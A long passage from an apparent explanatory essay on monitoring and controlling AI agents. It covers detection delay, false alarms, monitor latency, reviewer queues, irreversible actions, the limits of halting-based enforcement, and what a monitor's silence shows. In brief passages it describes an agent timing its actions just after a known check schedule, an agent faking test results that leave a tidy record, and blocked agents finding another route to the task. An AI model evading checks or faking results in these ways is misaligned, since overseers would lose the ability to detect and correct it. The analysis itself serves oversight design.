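Nagaraj and Lee stress that the numbers are illustrative and describe fitting such a model to real agents as the central open problem. There is no reference value for the information per look when an agent has followed a malicious instruction in a web page. Their simulations draw random data from the model itself, so they check the formulas and not any deployed system. In these simulations, the delay rose with the threshold at a rate within 2.1% of the prediction, but the delay itself differed from the formula by about 14%. A difference of that size matters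 to an operator near the limit. With looks every 0.5 s, the trading agent's expected delay plus reaction is about 17.6 s, and a delay 14% longer would use up the whole 20 s.

### How many false alarms the example allows

In Lorden's theory, a false-alarm level of 0.001 is a rate per look. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to text as a language model writes it, and likewise equates an average of 100 steps between false alarms with a level of 0.01. If Nagaraj and Lee's $\alpha$ has this meaning, the trading monitor may raise a false alarm once per 1,000 looks. At ten looks a second, that is one every 100 seconds, or 864 a day. A trading desk would soon abandon an automatic brake that stopped its agent that often.

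Reducing false alarms adds little delay because the delay grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. A day contains 864,000 looks, so one false alarm a day means $\alpha = 1/864{,}000$ and $\ln(1/\alpha) \approx 13.67$. The expected delay becomes $0.1 \times (0.5 + 13.67/0.2)$, or about 6.9 s. This change eliminates 863 false alarms a day and adds less than 3.5 s of delay, keeping the total well under 20 s.

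The coding agent has less time to spare. Its level of 0.01 with one look a second also allows a false alarm every 100 seconds. Reducing that to one a day raises its delay plus reaction from 47 s to about 115 s, which is longer than its escape time of 100 s. The monitor would then have to look about every 0.86 s or faster. Looking more often helps only if the extra looks bring new evidence. The formula treats all looks as independent, however close together, but an overseer learns no more from two looks than from one if the agent has done nothing in between.

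### Several monitors and one schedule

A company with several monitors can have them all look at the same moment or spread their looks out. Nagaraj and Lee compare schedules with the same total number of looks. Suppose four monitors each look once a minute:

| Schedule | Longest time without a look |
|---|---|
| All at once | 60 s |
| Staggered, one every 15 s | 15 s |
| Staggered, each at a random moment within its 15 s slot | At most 30 s |
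| Each at random, once a minute on average | Typically about 130 s over a day |

The statistical part of the delay, the time it takes to gather enough evidence, is on average the same for all four schedules because each averages four looks a minute. If the monitors need 34.5 looks in total, as in the trading example, that takes about 8.6 minutes. Staggering the looks shortens only the average wait for the first one, from 30 s to 7.5 s.

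Staggering helps much more when a single look is enough. If the company runs four copies of its transcript reader and starts one every 15 minutes, one of them detects the 14:05 deletion at 14:15 instead of 15:00. The engineer then takes six minutes and the restoration takes ten, so the restoration ends at 14:31, one minute after the warehouse collects the orders. With five copies and a start every 12 minutes, it ends at 14:28.

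If the monitors' checks are staggered at regular intervals, an agent that knows the schedule could act just after a check. Fully random checks avoid this, but they sometimes leave a long gap by chance. Nagaraj and Lee recommend checking at random moments within fixed slots, because this keeps an upper limit on the gap. Changing the schedule does not remove a blind spot that all the monitors share.

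### How long each look takes

The delay formula omits the time a monitor takes to reach a verdict. When the monitor is a language model, that time can be longer than all the other delays combined. Several papers measured it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) runs quick deterministic checks on the record of an agent's actions and passes only 3.1% of decisions to a language model. *StepGuard* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) each describe a model trained to check an agent's tool calls. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes TRIAD, a guard that returns its objections to the agent so the agent can revise its plan. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares a language model that reasons about each action with a readout, a small calculation on the agent's internal activations.

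| Check | Time per check | The agent's own step |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of activations (*The Agent Knew*) | 9 to 19 millionths of a second | 5.8 to 30 s |
| Deterministic checks (*Agent-Sentry*) | Under 0.01 s for a whole run | |
| Small guard that gives a bare verdict (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 0.15 s | 3.75 s |
| Trained guard (*StepGuard*) | 0.6 s | |
| Language model as judge (*Agent-Sentry*) | 1.2 s | |
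| Guard that gives reasons (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1.57 s | 3.75 s |
| TRIAD, including the agent's revisions | 5.1 s on average, 24 s at most | 1.88 s |
| Language model that reasons at length (*The Agent Knew*) | 33 s | 5.8 to 30 s |

The check times in the table vary by a factor of more than a million. The table is not a ranking, because the hardware and tasks differed, and it leaves out how well each check detects anything. A 33-second check takes longer than the trading agent's entire escape time. The fastest agent in that comparison takes 5.8 s per turn, so it could take five more turns before a monitor running in parallel finished checking the first.

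A company can check frequently even with a slow monitor by running many copies at once. If a judge takes 1.2 s per check, 12 copies taking turns can start a check every 0.1 s. The 1.2 s then adds to the total delay only once, raising it from 3.55 s to 4.75 s in the trading example. The 33-second monitor would need 330 copies to check that often, and each verdict would still be based on data 33 s old.

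A slow gate delays only the agent, but the delay can give a user in a hurry a reason to switch the gate off. TRIAD raised the average time per step from 1.88 s to 6.98 s. The deterministic checks in *Agent-Sentry* keep the average delay to 0.07 s per run, compared with 2.4 s if the language model judged every action.

The fastest monitor may also leave more work for the operator. The small guard in the *SAFETY SENTRY* comparison takes 0.15 s but outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so an operator has to review the whole situation by hand. The slower guard takes 1.4 s longer but provides a reason and, where needed, a question for the operator. If this saves the operator a minute of reaction time, the overall response is faster.

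### The queue behind the monitor

Reaction time also depends on how many other alerts are waiting. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the monitor raises an alert on 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 1,000 alerts a day. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes between them and can clear 960. The remaining 40 wait until the next day, when 1,000 more arrive.

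If the shifts cover the whole day evenly, the team clears 40 alerts an hour, so the wait grows by an hour each day. After one day, the wait alone is longer than the 25 minutes the company had to save its shipment. After a week, a new alert waits about seven hours, even though the monitor and the reviewers are as fast as before. An eleventh reviewer would be enough on average, but alerts that arrive in bursts would still have to wait. If the agents' activity doubled, the company would need 21 reviewers.

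*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general condition for reviewing the output of AI systems. The number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. The ten reviewers could meet this condition by spending 12 seconds less on each alert, but they would be under pressure to cut more if the volume kept growing. The paper cites the example of patent examiners. When a promotion leaves them fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

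Five minutes per review may be too little. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that a trained person needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice agent. At that pace, ten reviewers would get through 600 to 800 conversations a day. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people had 90 minutes of working time to check each AI research project for sabotage. At that rate, the same ten reviewers would finish about 53 projects a day, but the experimenters chose the 90-minute limit, so it does not measure how long such a check needs.

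AI companies already have far more flagged material than people can read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which relies on the company's voluntary reporting, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. At five minutes each, those 50 take about four hours, while reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 8,300 hours a week, the full-time work of about 208 people. AI agents often screen the material first and decide what people will see, so the detection delay for most problems depends on those agents.

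*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that an organisation set a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When alerts exceed that limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents reduces new alerts, and if each agent waits while its alert is in the queue, the backlog delays work without making it less safe. The paper would also let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

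When the classifier blocks an action by Anthropic's coding agent, it returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If people reviewed every block instead, the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured would give them 4,000 wrong blocks to review per million checked actions. At five minutes per block, that would occupy about 42 reviewers for an eight-hour day.

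Reviewers can also start with the alerts that have the least time left. If 50 of the day's 1,000 alerts concern harms that will be final within the hour, reviewers can reach those almost immediately while the others wait. But someone has to estimate each alert's intervention window before anyone has investigated it, and an urgent alert mislabeled as less urgent will wait with the rest.

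## Actions that cannot be undone

Some harms cannot be undone by the time an alert exists, so reviewing the alert sooner would not prevent them. Suppose the company now also lets its agent pay refunds and publish release notes on a public website. The agent might send $9,000 to the wrong account through an instant-payment system, and the money would be gone before the monitor's next check. It might include a customer's home address in the release notes, which strangers could copy as soon as the notes are published. It might also delete a database that has no backup.

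In all three cases, the harmful action cannot be undone, so the intervention window after it is practically zero, and even the fastest monitor would react too late. Only an earlier signal could help, such as a line in the agent's chain of thought naming the wrong customer, and there may not be one.

Whether an action can be undone depends on its circumstances. A deletion is recoverable if there is a backup. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, which stops further access but doesn't recover data that somebody has already copied. *MMLA* (2026), a proposed learning architecture for AI systems, points out that a rollback can restore a digital state but can't automatically undo a disclosure, a transaction or a decision a person has already made. For example, a warehouse manager might send the afternoon shift home because the orders table is empty, and restoring the table would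 not bring the workers back.

### A probability that no monitor changes

Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a mathematical result. Suppose irreversible events arrive at random at an average rate $L$, whatever the monitors do. Divide a period $T$ into $n$ short slices, each with a chance of about $LT/n$ of containing an event. The chance that every slice is free of events is $(1 - LT/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-LT}$ as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one event is therefore

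$$P = 1 - e^{-LT}$$

At a rate of 0.01 a day over 30 days, $LT$ is 0.3 and the chance is 26%. Cutting the rate tenfold reduces the chance to 3%.

| Rate per day | Chance within 30 days | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 31% |

Rates add up across agents. If the company runs fifty independent copies, each at the lower rate, the chance of at least one event within 30 days is 78%.

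The formula has no term for monitoring. Adding monitors, checking more often, lowering the alert threshold and granting more authority to intervene all leave the probability unchanged, so Nagaraj and Lee call the result policy-invariance. In their model, the operator can reduce the probability only by lowering $L$ in advance, which means taking the action out of the agent's reach. They use this to explain existing practices. For example, a trading desk sets a hard limit on order size at the gateway through which orders leave because it can't take back an oversized trade once it has gone through.

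### The assumption carries the result

The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the irreversible step takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions the agent has available. Under these assumptions, monitoring can't affect the rate or a probability calculated from it. Their simulation doesn't test the assumptions. As they acknowledge, it sets the timing of catastrophes independently of the monitors, so the probability was bound to stay flat.

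A simulation in an earlier chapter of the same work gives a sense of how much this choice matters. In it, review can block the catastrophic action, and more review makes a catastrophe less likely, down to a floor of about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is still about 660 catastrophes, which is a good reason not to rely on review. For the theorem that follows, Nagaraj and Lee instead assume that review has no effect on catastrophes. With losses of at least $50,000 and a catastrophe in about 0.59% of sessions, they calculate that the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions is at least $29,700, while the tolerated limit is $2,500. Under their assumption, more review cannot bring the loss down to that limit.

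A halt helps only if it comes before the irreversible step. The argument for assuming it will come too late is that the controller learns of the step only when it happens. That is true of a monitor that reacts to the step itself, but the argument leaves out monitors that react to something earlier.

Suppose a healthy agent never sends a bad payment, while one that has misread its task sends about one an hour, at random. If the faulty agent is left alone for eight hours, it is almost certain to send at least one. If the counter and the engineer stop it after seven minutes, the chance is 11%. Each payment is still instant and final, but the agent has much less time to send one. Nagaraj and Lee consider a rate that rises when the agent goes wrong, but their result holds in that case only because they also assume that no intervention changes how long the agent stays in that condition. The minimum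 probability they derive then uses the agent's lowest rate, which is zero in this example, so the minimum is also zero.

Their runtime interventions include revoking one of the agent's permissions once the monitors suspect a violation. This is also in tension with their claim that taking an action out of the agent's reach lowers the rate.

The result seems safest when narrowed to the claim that monitoring can't reduce the chance of an irreversible action that comes without any earlier signal. Nagaraj and Lee have no data on how many of an agent's irreversible mistakes are like that.

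They also state that the assumption stops holding when an action becomes final only some time after it starts. Monitoring can then matter again, and it matters more as that time grows beyond the detection delay plus the reaction time. Suppose the company holds every refund for 30 minutes. The counter and the engineer need seven minutes, so they can cancel a wrong refund in time, but the hourly transcript reader may still be too late. A five-minute hold would be too short for either.

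Nagaraj and Lee classify such a delay as prevention, because the operator builds it in beforehand. But if nobody checks the held refunds, the wrong one simply goes out half an hour later. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a formula that makes the division of labour clear. The chance of containing a failure is

$$d \times t \times c$$

where $d$ is the chance of detecting it, $t$ the chance of then intervening in time, and $c$ the chance that a timely intervention contains it. With instant payments $t$ is zero, so the product is zero even for a monitor that detects everything. If the hold raises $t$ to 90%, and $d$ and $c$ are 80% and 95%, the company contains 68% of its wrong refunds. The hold supplies the time and the monitor supplies the detection, and neither achieves anything alone. These are averages. *R-BED* warns that a policy can lower the expected loss and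 leave the loss under stress unchanged, because a burst of failures with one cause can exhaust the people who respond.

### Is a gate a monitor?

Nagaraj and Lee class human approval as a runtime measure when detection triggers it, and as a structural measure when it is a built-in confirmation step. The engineer who clicks "approve" might not notice any difference. *LERA* (2026), a proposed architecture for automated systems with irreversible effects, makes its gate structural by keeping the path to execution inaccessible until the conditions for approval are met. *LERA* rejects the description of this gate as a procedural checkpoint.

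Requiring approval for an action combines prevention with monitoring. If every refund above $1,000 has to wait for an engineer's approval, the wait is prevention, because it happens whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The engineer's decision is monitoring, because the engineer can misjudge a refund. If only refunds that a classifier flags as suspicious have to wait, the wait also depends on detection, and a refund that the classifier misses goes through without waiting.

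How much a gate lowers the rate of irreversible events therefore depends on who or what decides. At a rate of 0.01 a day, the chance of at least one such event in 30 days is 26%. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, reviewers refused 13.6% of the commands and a classifier blocked 89%. Applied here, the reviewers' rate would lower the 30-day chance to 23%, and the classifier's would lower it to 3%, about as much as a tenfold cut in the rate of events. The test used shell commands rather than refunds, so these figures are only a rough guide. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them, but Anthropic takes it as a sign that review can become habitual.

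A hard limit doesn't require judgement about each case. A gateway that rejects every refund above $5,000 isn't subject to fatigue and is very unlikely to misread a number, but it also lets through a wrong refund of $4,900.

Requiring approval can prevent an irreversible action only if the action waits for the approval. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports tests of the stop and approval functions in agent frameworks. It describes cases in which an action takes effect while the run is paused for approval, and one widely used framework that asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run.

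### What watching and halting can enforce

Suppose the company had a perfect gate, one that sees every step before it happens, never misjudges it and can always stop the agent. There would still be rules it couldn't enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved this for any mechanism that works only by watching a system's steps and halting the system when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some particular bad thing never happens. If $G$ is the set of permitted runs, $\sigma$ is any run and $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps, $G$ is a safety property when

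$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin G$$

In words, every violation shows at a definite finite step, after which no continuation $\tau$ could make the run acceptable.

"Send no message after reading a file" is a rule of this kind. The mechanism only has to track whether the system has read a file, and it halts the system at the first attempt to send a message afterwards. Other restrictions that depend on a system's earlier actions also qualify, such as the history-based access rules that Basin et al. (2012) give as an example when refining Schneider's work.

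A monitor that works by halting the system cannot enforce the rule "every customer who pays receives the service." However long a customer has waited, the service might still come, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the seller would only ensure that the customer never receives it.

A mechanism that can only halt a system can't enforce a deadline. If the rule is that nobody may wait more than three days, the mechanism can detect a violation once the three days have passed, but it can't prevent one, because time keeps passing after the system stops. Schneider uses this kind of case to show that having violations occur at a definite moment is necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be enforceable by halting. A mechanism that can also act, for example by paying an overdue refund itself, can enforce some rules that halting can't.

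The theorem bears on leaks. A company usually wants no confidential information to reach outsiders, and Schneider explains that this cannot be judged from a single run. Whether a message carries information about a customer depends on what the message would have been if the customer's data had been different, and a watcher sees only the run that happened. The rule against sending after reading is a stricter substitute that prevents this kind of leak, provided the mechanism recognises every way of reading a file and every way of sending something. However, it also stops the agent from emailing a harmless status report once it has read a file.

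An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property. The theorem establishes which rules a monitor can enforce, but not how much useful work the agent can still do under those rules.

### What each preventive measure costs

When an action would leave too little time to respond, the company can remove the AI system's permission to take it or add a gate that requires a decision first. It can also use a delay, a staged release or a backup to create or extend the time in which the harm can be stopped or reversed.

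| Measure | What it costs | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing permissions | Work the agent can no longer do, and upkeep whenever its tasks change | Harm through the permissions it keeps |
| Delayed settlement | Waiting, for every legitimate transaction | Anything nobody detects during the delay |
| Staged release | Slower releases and several versions to maintain | Harm to the first group, and faults that appear late or only at scale |
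| Backups | Storage, time to restore, and loss of work done since the copy | Everything outside the systems the company can restore |
| Gates | Reviewers' time, or computing cost and some latency | Bad actions that the reviewer or classifier approves |

Removing an agent's permission to take an irreversible action is the most dependable way to prevent that action, but it makes the agent less useful. It also doesn't prevent all damage, since an agent that can't delete orders can still damage them by editing. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent's tools to an isolated environment, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

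Payments are easy to delay because the bank or the company can hold the money. A delay is harder to justify when a service is meant to be fast, as with an agent that answers customers in a live chat.

Staged release suits actions that affect many people. If the agent's software update goes to 40 of the company's 4,000 customers first, and its fault shows within an hour, the other 3,960 never encounter it. Staged release does not help with a single payment to the wrong account. It also requires monitoring the first group, because otherwise the later stages go ahead even if the update is faulty.

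*Parallax* (2026) describes a security design for agents that takes a snapshot before any action it classifies as destructive, such as overwriting a file or writing to a database. The snapshot covers whatever the action will affect. A person or program that later finds the action harmful can restore the earlier state as long as the snapshot exists. This works only if the action was classified correctly, and *Parallax* says the design can't guarantee to reverse effects outside the system. It recommends human approval before actions with such effects.

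A gate that needs a person's approval takes up reviewers' time and interrupts the agent whenever it is triggered. These interruptions matter more as runs get longer, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code's runs were getting longer. Anthropic also says that among its business customers, users of the automated gate complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The company is promoting its own product, and the people who switched may have been more productive anyway. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *the human in the loop illusion*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the automated gate is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Keeping human review careful is hard, given how the testers did with the planted commands.

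Since the measures miss different things, the company can match each one to an action. Its agent never needs to drop a table, so the company can remove that permission. The agent does need to correct orders, and snapshots cover most mistakes there. Refunds can wait 30 minutes, with approval for the large ones. Publishing release notes is harder to make safe, because if they contain a customer's home address, the disclosure can't be undone once one stranger has read it, even if the first audience is small. For irreversible actions in general, *MMLA* suggests that the learning system only propose the action and a separately governed program decide whether to carry it out, which for release notes amounts to a gate before publication.

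### When the stop does the damage

Stopping an agent can cause damage as well as interrupt its work. If the agent is flying a delivery drone, cutting the drone's power in mid-air may cause the crash that the monitor was meant to prevent. In software, revoking an agent's credentials while it is moving orders from one database table to another may leave some customers charged for orders that the warehouse can't see.

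How much the damage from stopping an agent matters depends on how many alerts are false. In the invented count of 1,000 transcripts, 16 of the 65 alerts were real problems. Suppose the company stopped the agent automatically at every alert, each stop did the same amount of damage, and a stop always prevented the harm when the problem was real. The stops would be worthwhile only if the average harm prevented per real problem were more than 65/16, or about four, times the damage of one stop. That would easily be true for a coding agent that loses twenty minutes of work at each stop, but almost certainly not for a drone that crashes at each one.

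*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which deals with groups of interacting agents, requires a feasible intervention to keep the probability of a specified harm below a ceiling and useful service above a floor. It calls for at least one such intervention at every stage of the system's growth, though not always the same one. Suppose the company adds a second agent that schedules deliveries from the first agent's output. Stopping the first agent used to be a nuisance, but now it would also halt deliveries. If that would take service below the floor, then before connecting the two agents the company needs another way to intervene, such as switching the scheduling to the last verified list of orders.

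For physical systems, the better intervention is usually to move to a safe state instead of halting. For example, a drone lands, or a crane lowers its load before it stops. The time this takes counts towards the reaction time. If lowering the load takes 40 seconds, an alert 30 seconds before a collision is too late, even if the controller responds immediately. Nagaraj and Lee's model treats interventions as instant resets with a guaranteed effect, though they acknowledge that real interventions have latency and uncertain results. Reaching a safe state also requires a working control system. The rule "Keep the drone in the air until it can land" requires action, so a mechanism that can only halt the drone can't enforce it.

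## What the absence of an alarm shows

A day without alerts supports the assumption that the agent has behaved only if the monitors would probably have raised an alert had it been causing harm. The company's monitors raise no alert on most days, and the engineer assumes on those days that the agent has behaved.

A monitor's silence is evidence of safety if and only if its sensitivity (the chance of an alert when something is wrong) is higher than its false-alarm rate (the chance of an alert when nothing is wrong). An unplugged monitor never raises an alert, so both rates are zero and its silence provides no evidence. The same is true of a monitor that flags one transcript in ten at random, because both of its rates are 10%.

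The absence of an alert can even be evidence of a problem. Suppose the transcript reader mostly flags messy sessions, full of failed commands and retries. Honest debugging often produces such sessions, while an agent that fakes a test result may leave a tidy record. The reader's sensitivity to faked results could then be lower than its false-alarm rate, and a session without an alert would be slightly more likely than average to contain a faked result.

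### Where the slogan holds and where it fails

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins, which enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that mattered to doctors was real. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

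By the usual convention, a trial of two identical treatments also gives a significant result about 5% of the time. The trial's sensitivity was therefore about the same as its false-alarm rate, and the lack of a significant result was evidence of almost nothing. Non-significant results from several weak trials can also mislead a whole field. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which found a significant effect on deaths. Together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality, but doctors were slow to appreciate it because most of the individual results looked negative.

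The slogan is too strong as a general rule, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, explains why in a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib. An overseer's estimate of the risk before looking is a weighted average of the estimates they would hold after an alert and after silence, so if an alert would raise the estimate, silence must lower it. How much it falls depends on how likely an alert would be if the danger were real. A gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that an intermediate species never existed, because few animals leave fossils, while seeing no elephant in a living room is strong evidence that none is there, because an elephant would be hard to miss.

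Philosophers have defended milder readings of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". One is that absence of evidence is usually only weak evidence. Another applies the slogan only to objective evidence, which rests on probabilities that have some basis beyond a person's opinion. The basis for those probabilities matters when judging a monitor. An engineer who thinks the transcript reader would surely have noticed a problem has a reason to feel reassured when it reports none, but that reason is only as good as the guess. If somebody has planted 200 known problems and counted how many the reader reported, the engineer can rely on a measurement instead.

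### Bayes' rule for silence

Let $r$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that a session contains a real problem. Let $s$ be the monitor's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a problem after the monitor has stayed silent:

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s) + (1-r)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the share of all sessions in which the monitor misses a problem, and the denominator is the share that end without an alert. The table shows this calculation for 100,000 sessions, with a prior risk of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

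| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a problem | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Problem, no alert | 100 | 900 |
| Harmless, no alert | 98,010 | 98,010 |
| Risk after silence | 0.10% | 0.91% |

When the better monitor raises no alert, the risk of a problem falls from 1% to about 0.10%, while silence from the worse monitor barely changes it. The better monitor raises an alert on 1.89% of sessions, and about 48% of those contain a problem. Averaging that 48% with the 0.10% for silent sessions, weighted by the share of sessions in each group, gives the original 1%.

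In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the testers caught 13.6% of them and the classifier caught 89%. If both had a false-alarm rate of 1%, a tester's approval would lower a 1% risk to 0.87%, and the classifier's would lower it to 0.11%.

A high false-alarm rate makes silence less reassuring, but the effect is modest. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, the risk after silence is 0.2%. The prior matters more, because silence from the better monitor divides the odds of a problem by about ten, whatever they were before. An overseer who started at 20% would end at 2.5%. Two people who agree about how well a monitor works can therefore disagree about whether a silent session is safe enough if their priors differ.

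### Why quiet days stop adding up

If one quiet day divides the odds of a problem by ten, two quiet days divide them by a hundred only when the monitor's misses are independent, so that each day brings a new chance to detect the problem. A monitor with a blind spot for the problem will miss it every day.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new agent has a lasting fault. A monitor that can detect the fault has a 50% chance of doing so each day, and it never raises a false alarm. The table compares an engineer who is sure that the monitor can detect the fault with one who thinks there is a 10% chance that it cannot.

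| Quiet days | Risk if the monitor can certainly detect the fault | Risk with a 10% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 30 | About 1 in 100 billion | 0.10% |

With a chance $b$ of a blind spot, the probability that a faulty agent produces $n$ quiet days is

$$b + (1-b)(1-s)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays constant, so the risk levels off at $rb/(rb + 1 - r)$, which is about 0.1% here. After ten quiet days, a blind spot accounts for about 99% of the remaining risk, so further quiet days barely reduce it. The 1 in 100 billion in the middle column is wrong because it comes from multiplying daily miss rates without allowing for a blind spot. That calculation is valid only if we are completely certain that the monitor works on a kind of fault nobody has seen.

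Lowering the floor requires lowering the 10% chance that the monitor is blind. If tests with planted cases cut that chance to 5%, the floor falls to 0.05%. Alternatively, adding a second monitor with an independent 10% chance of being blind would lower the floor to 0.01%. A second copy of the same transcript reader would not lower the floor, because it would have the same blind spots as the first.

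### The rule of three

Stating how much risk the data still allow is more useful than reporting "we found nothing". In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) criticised the conclusion from a trial that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections. The trial's 95% confidence interval still included a reduction in risk of 18 percentage points.

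When the number of observed events is zero, there is a simple way to calculate such a limit. If each run of an agent independently has a chance $p$ of causing a certain harm, the chance of $n$ runs without it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

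For an agent with no harmful events in 3,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful events is 0.1%. If the agent then runs a million times a day, that bound allows up to 1,000 harmful events a day. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a clean record of 3,000 runs would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, not that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 0.1%.

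The rule assumes that every event is detected. A monitor with sensitivity $s$ reports events at the rate $sp$, so the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, and halving the sensitivity doubles the bound.

| Sensitivity | Bound after 3,000 silent runs | Events a day the bound allows at a million runs | Silent runs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 2,000 | 6,000 |
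| 13.6% (the testers' rate) | 0.74% | 7,400 | 22,000 |

The bound also depends on the runs being independent. If the 3,000 runs are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent does nearly the same thing every time, the company has learned little more than it would from 30 runs, for which the bound is about 10%. It also depends on the test runs resembling the runs in service. Three thousand clean sessions in which the agent corrects addresses give no bound for sessions in which it handles refunds. The same problem arises when the model is updated, because the old runs came from a different system.

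Statisticians have criticised the rule for being too pessimistic in some uses. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when people combine several of these bounds. Suppose each of the 3,000 clean runs had ten steps. The rule gives a bound of 0.1% for each step, and adding the ten bounds gives 1% for the whole run, although the same data directly support a whole-run bound of 0.1%.

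*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can be counterproductive when used in a later decision. It recommends a full Bayesian calculation with a prior based on what is already known about the risk. A prior meant to express ignorance works less well, because there is more than one such prior. After 3,000 clean runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.033%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.017%. Both are well below the 95% bound of 0.1%, and they differ by a factor of two even though the data are the same.

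The harm from an error depends on its cost as well as its probability, so a low bound on probability does not guarantee a low bound on harm. At a million runs a day, an error that costs $20 and happens in 0.1% of runs costs $20,000 a day. A wrong payment of $9,000 in 0.001% of runs costs $90,000 a day, although it is a hundred times rarer. Testing for both errors until the bound reaches the same fixed percentage would ignore this difference in harm.

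### Learning more from each test

The rule of three makes rare harms expensive to rule out. Showing that an event happens less than once in a million runs takes three million silent runs and a monitor that misses nothing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a one-in-a-million chance per query produces an average of one harmful output a day at a million queries. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.)

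Language models choose their words partly at random, so one harmless answer doesn't show that the next will be harmless. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' training. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

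Nobody can afford 10,000 answers to every question, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, drew answers from this altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the altered one does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

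$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

If a harmful answer is 40 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one fortieth of a harmful answer. The method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Plain sampling would probably find no harmful answers in 500, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6%, about 60 times the true probability. But the method needs access to the model's internals.

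Anthropic researchers and colleagues tried to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated for each query the probability that it produces a given bad output. They then looked at how the worst of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

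$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = c + d \ln n$$

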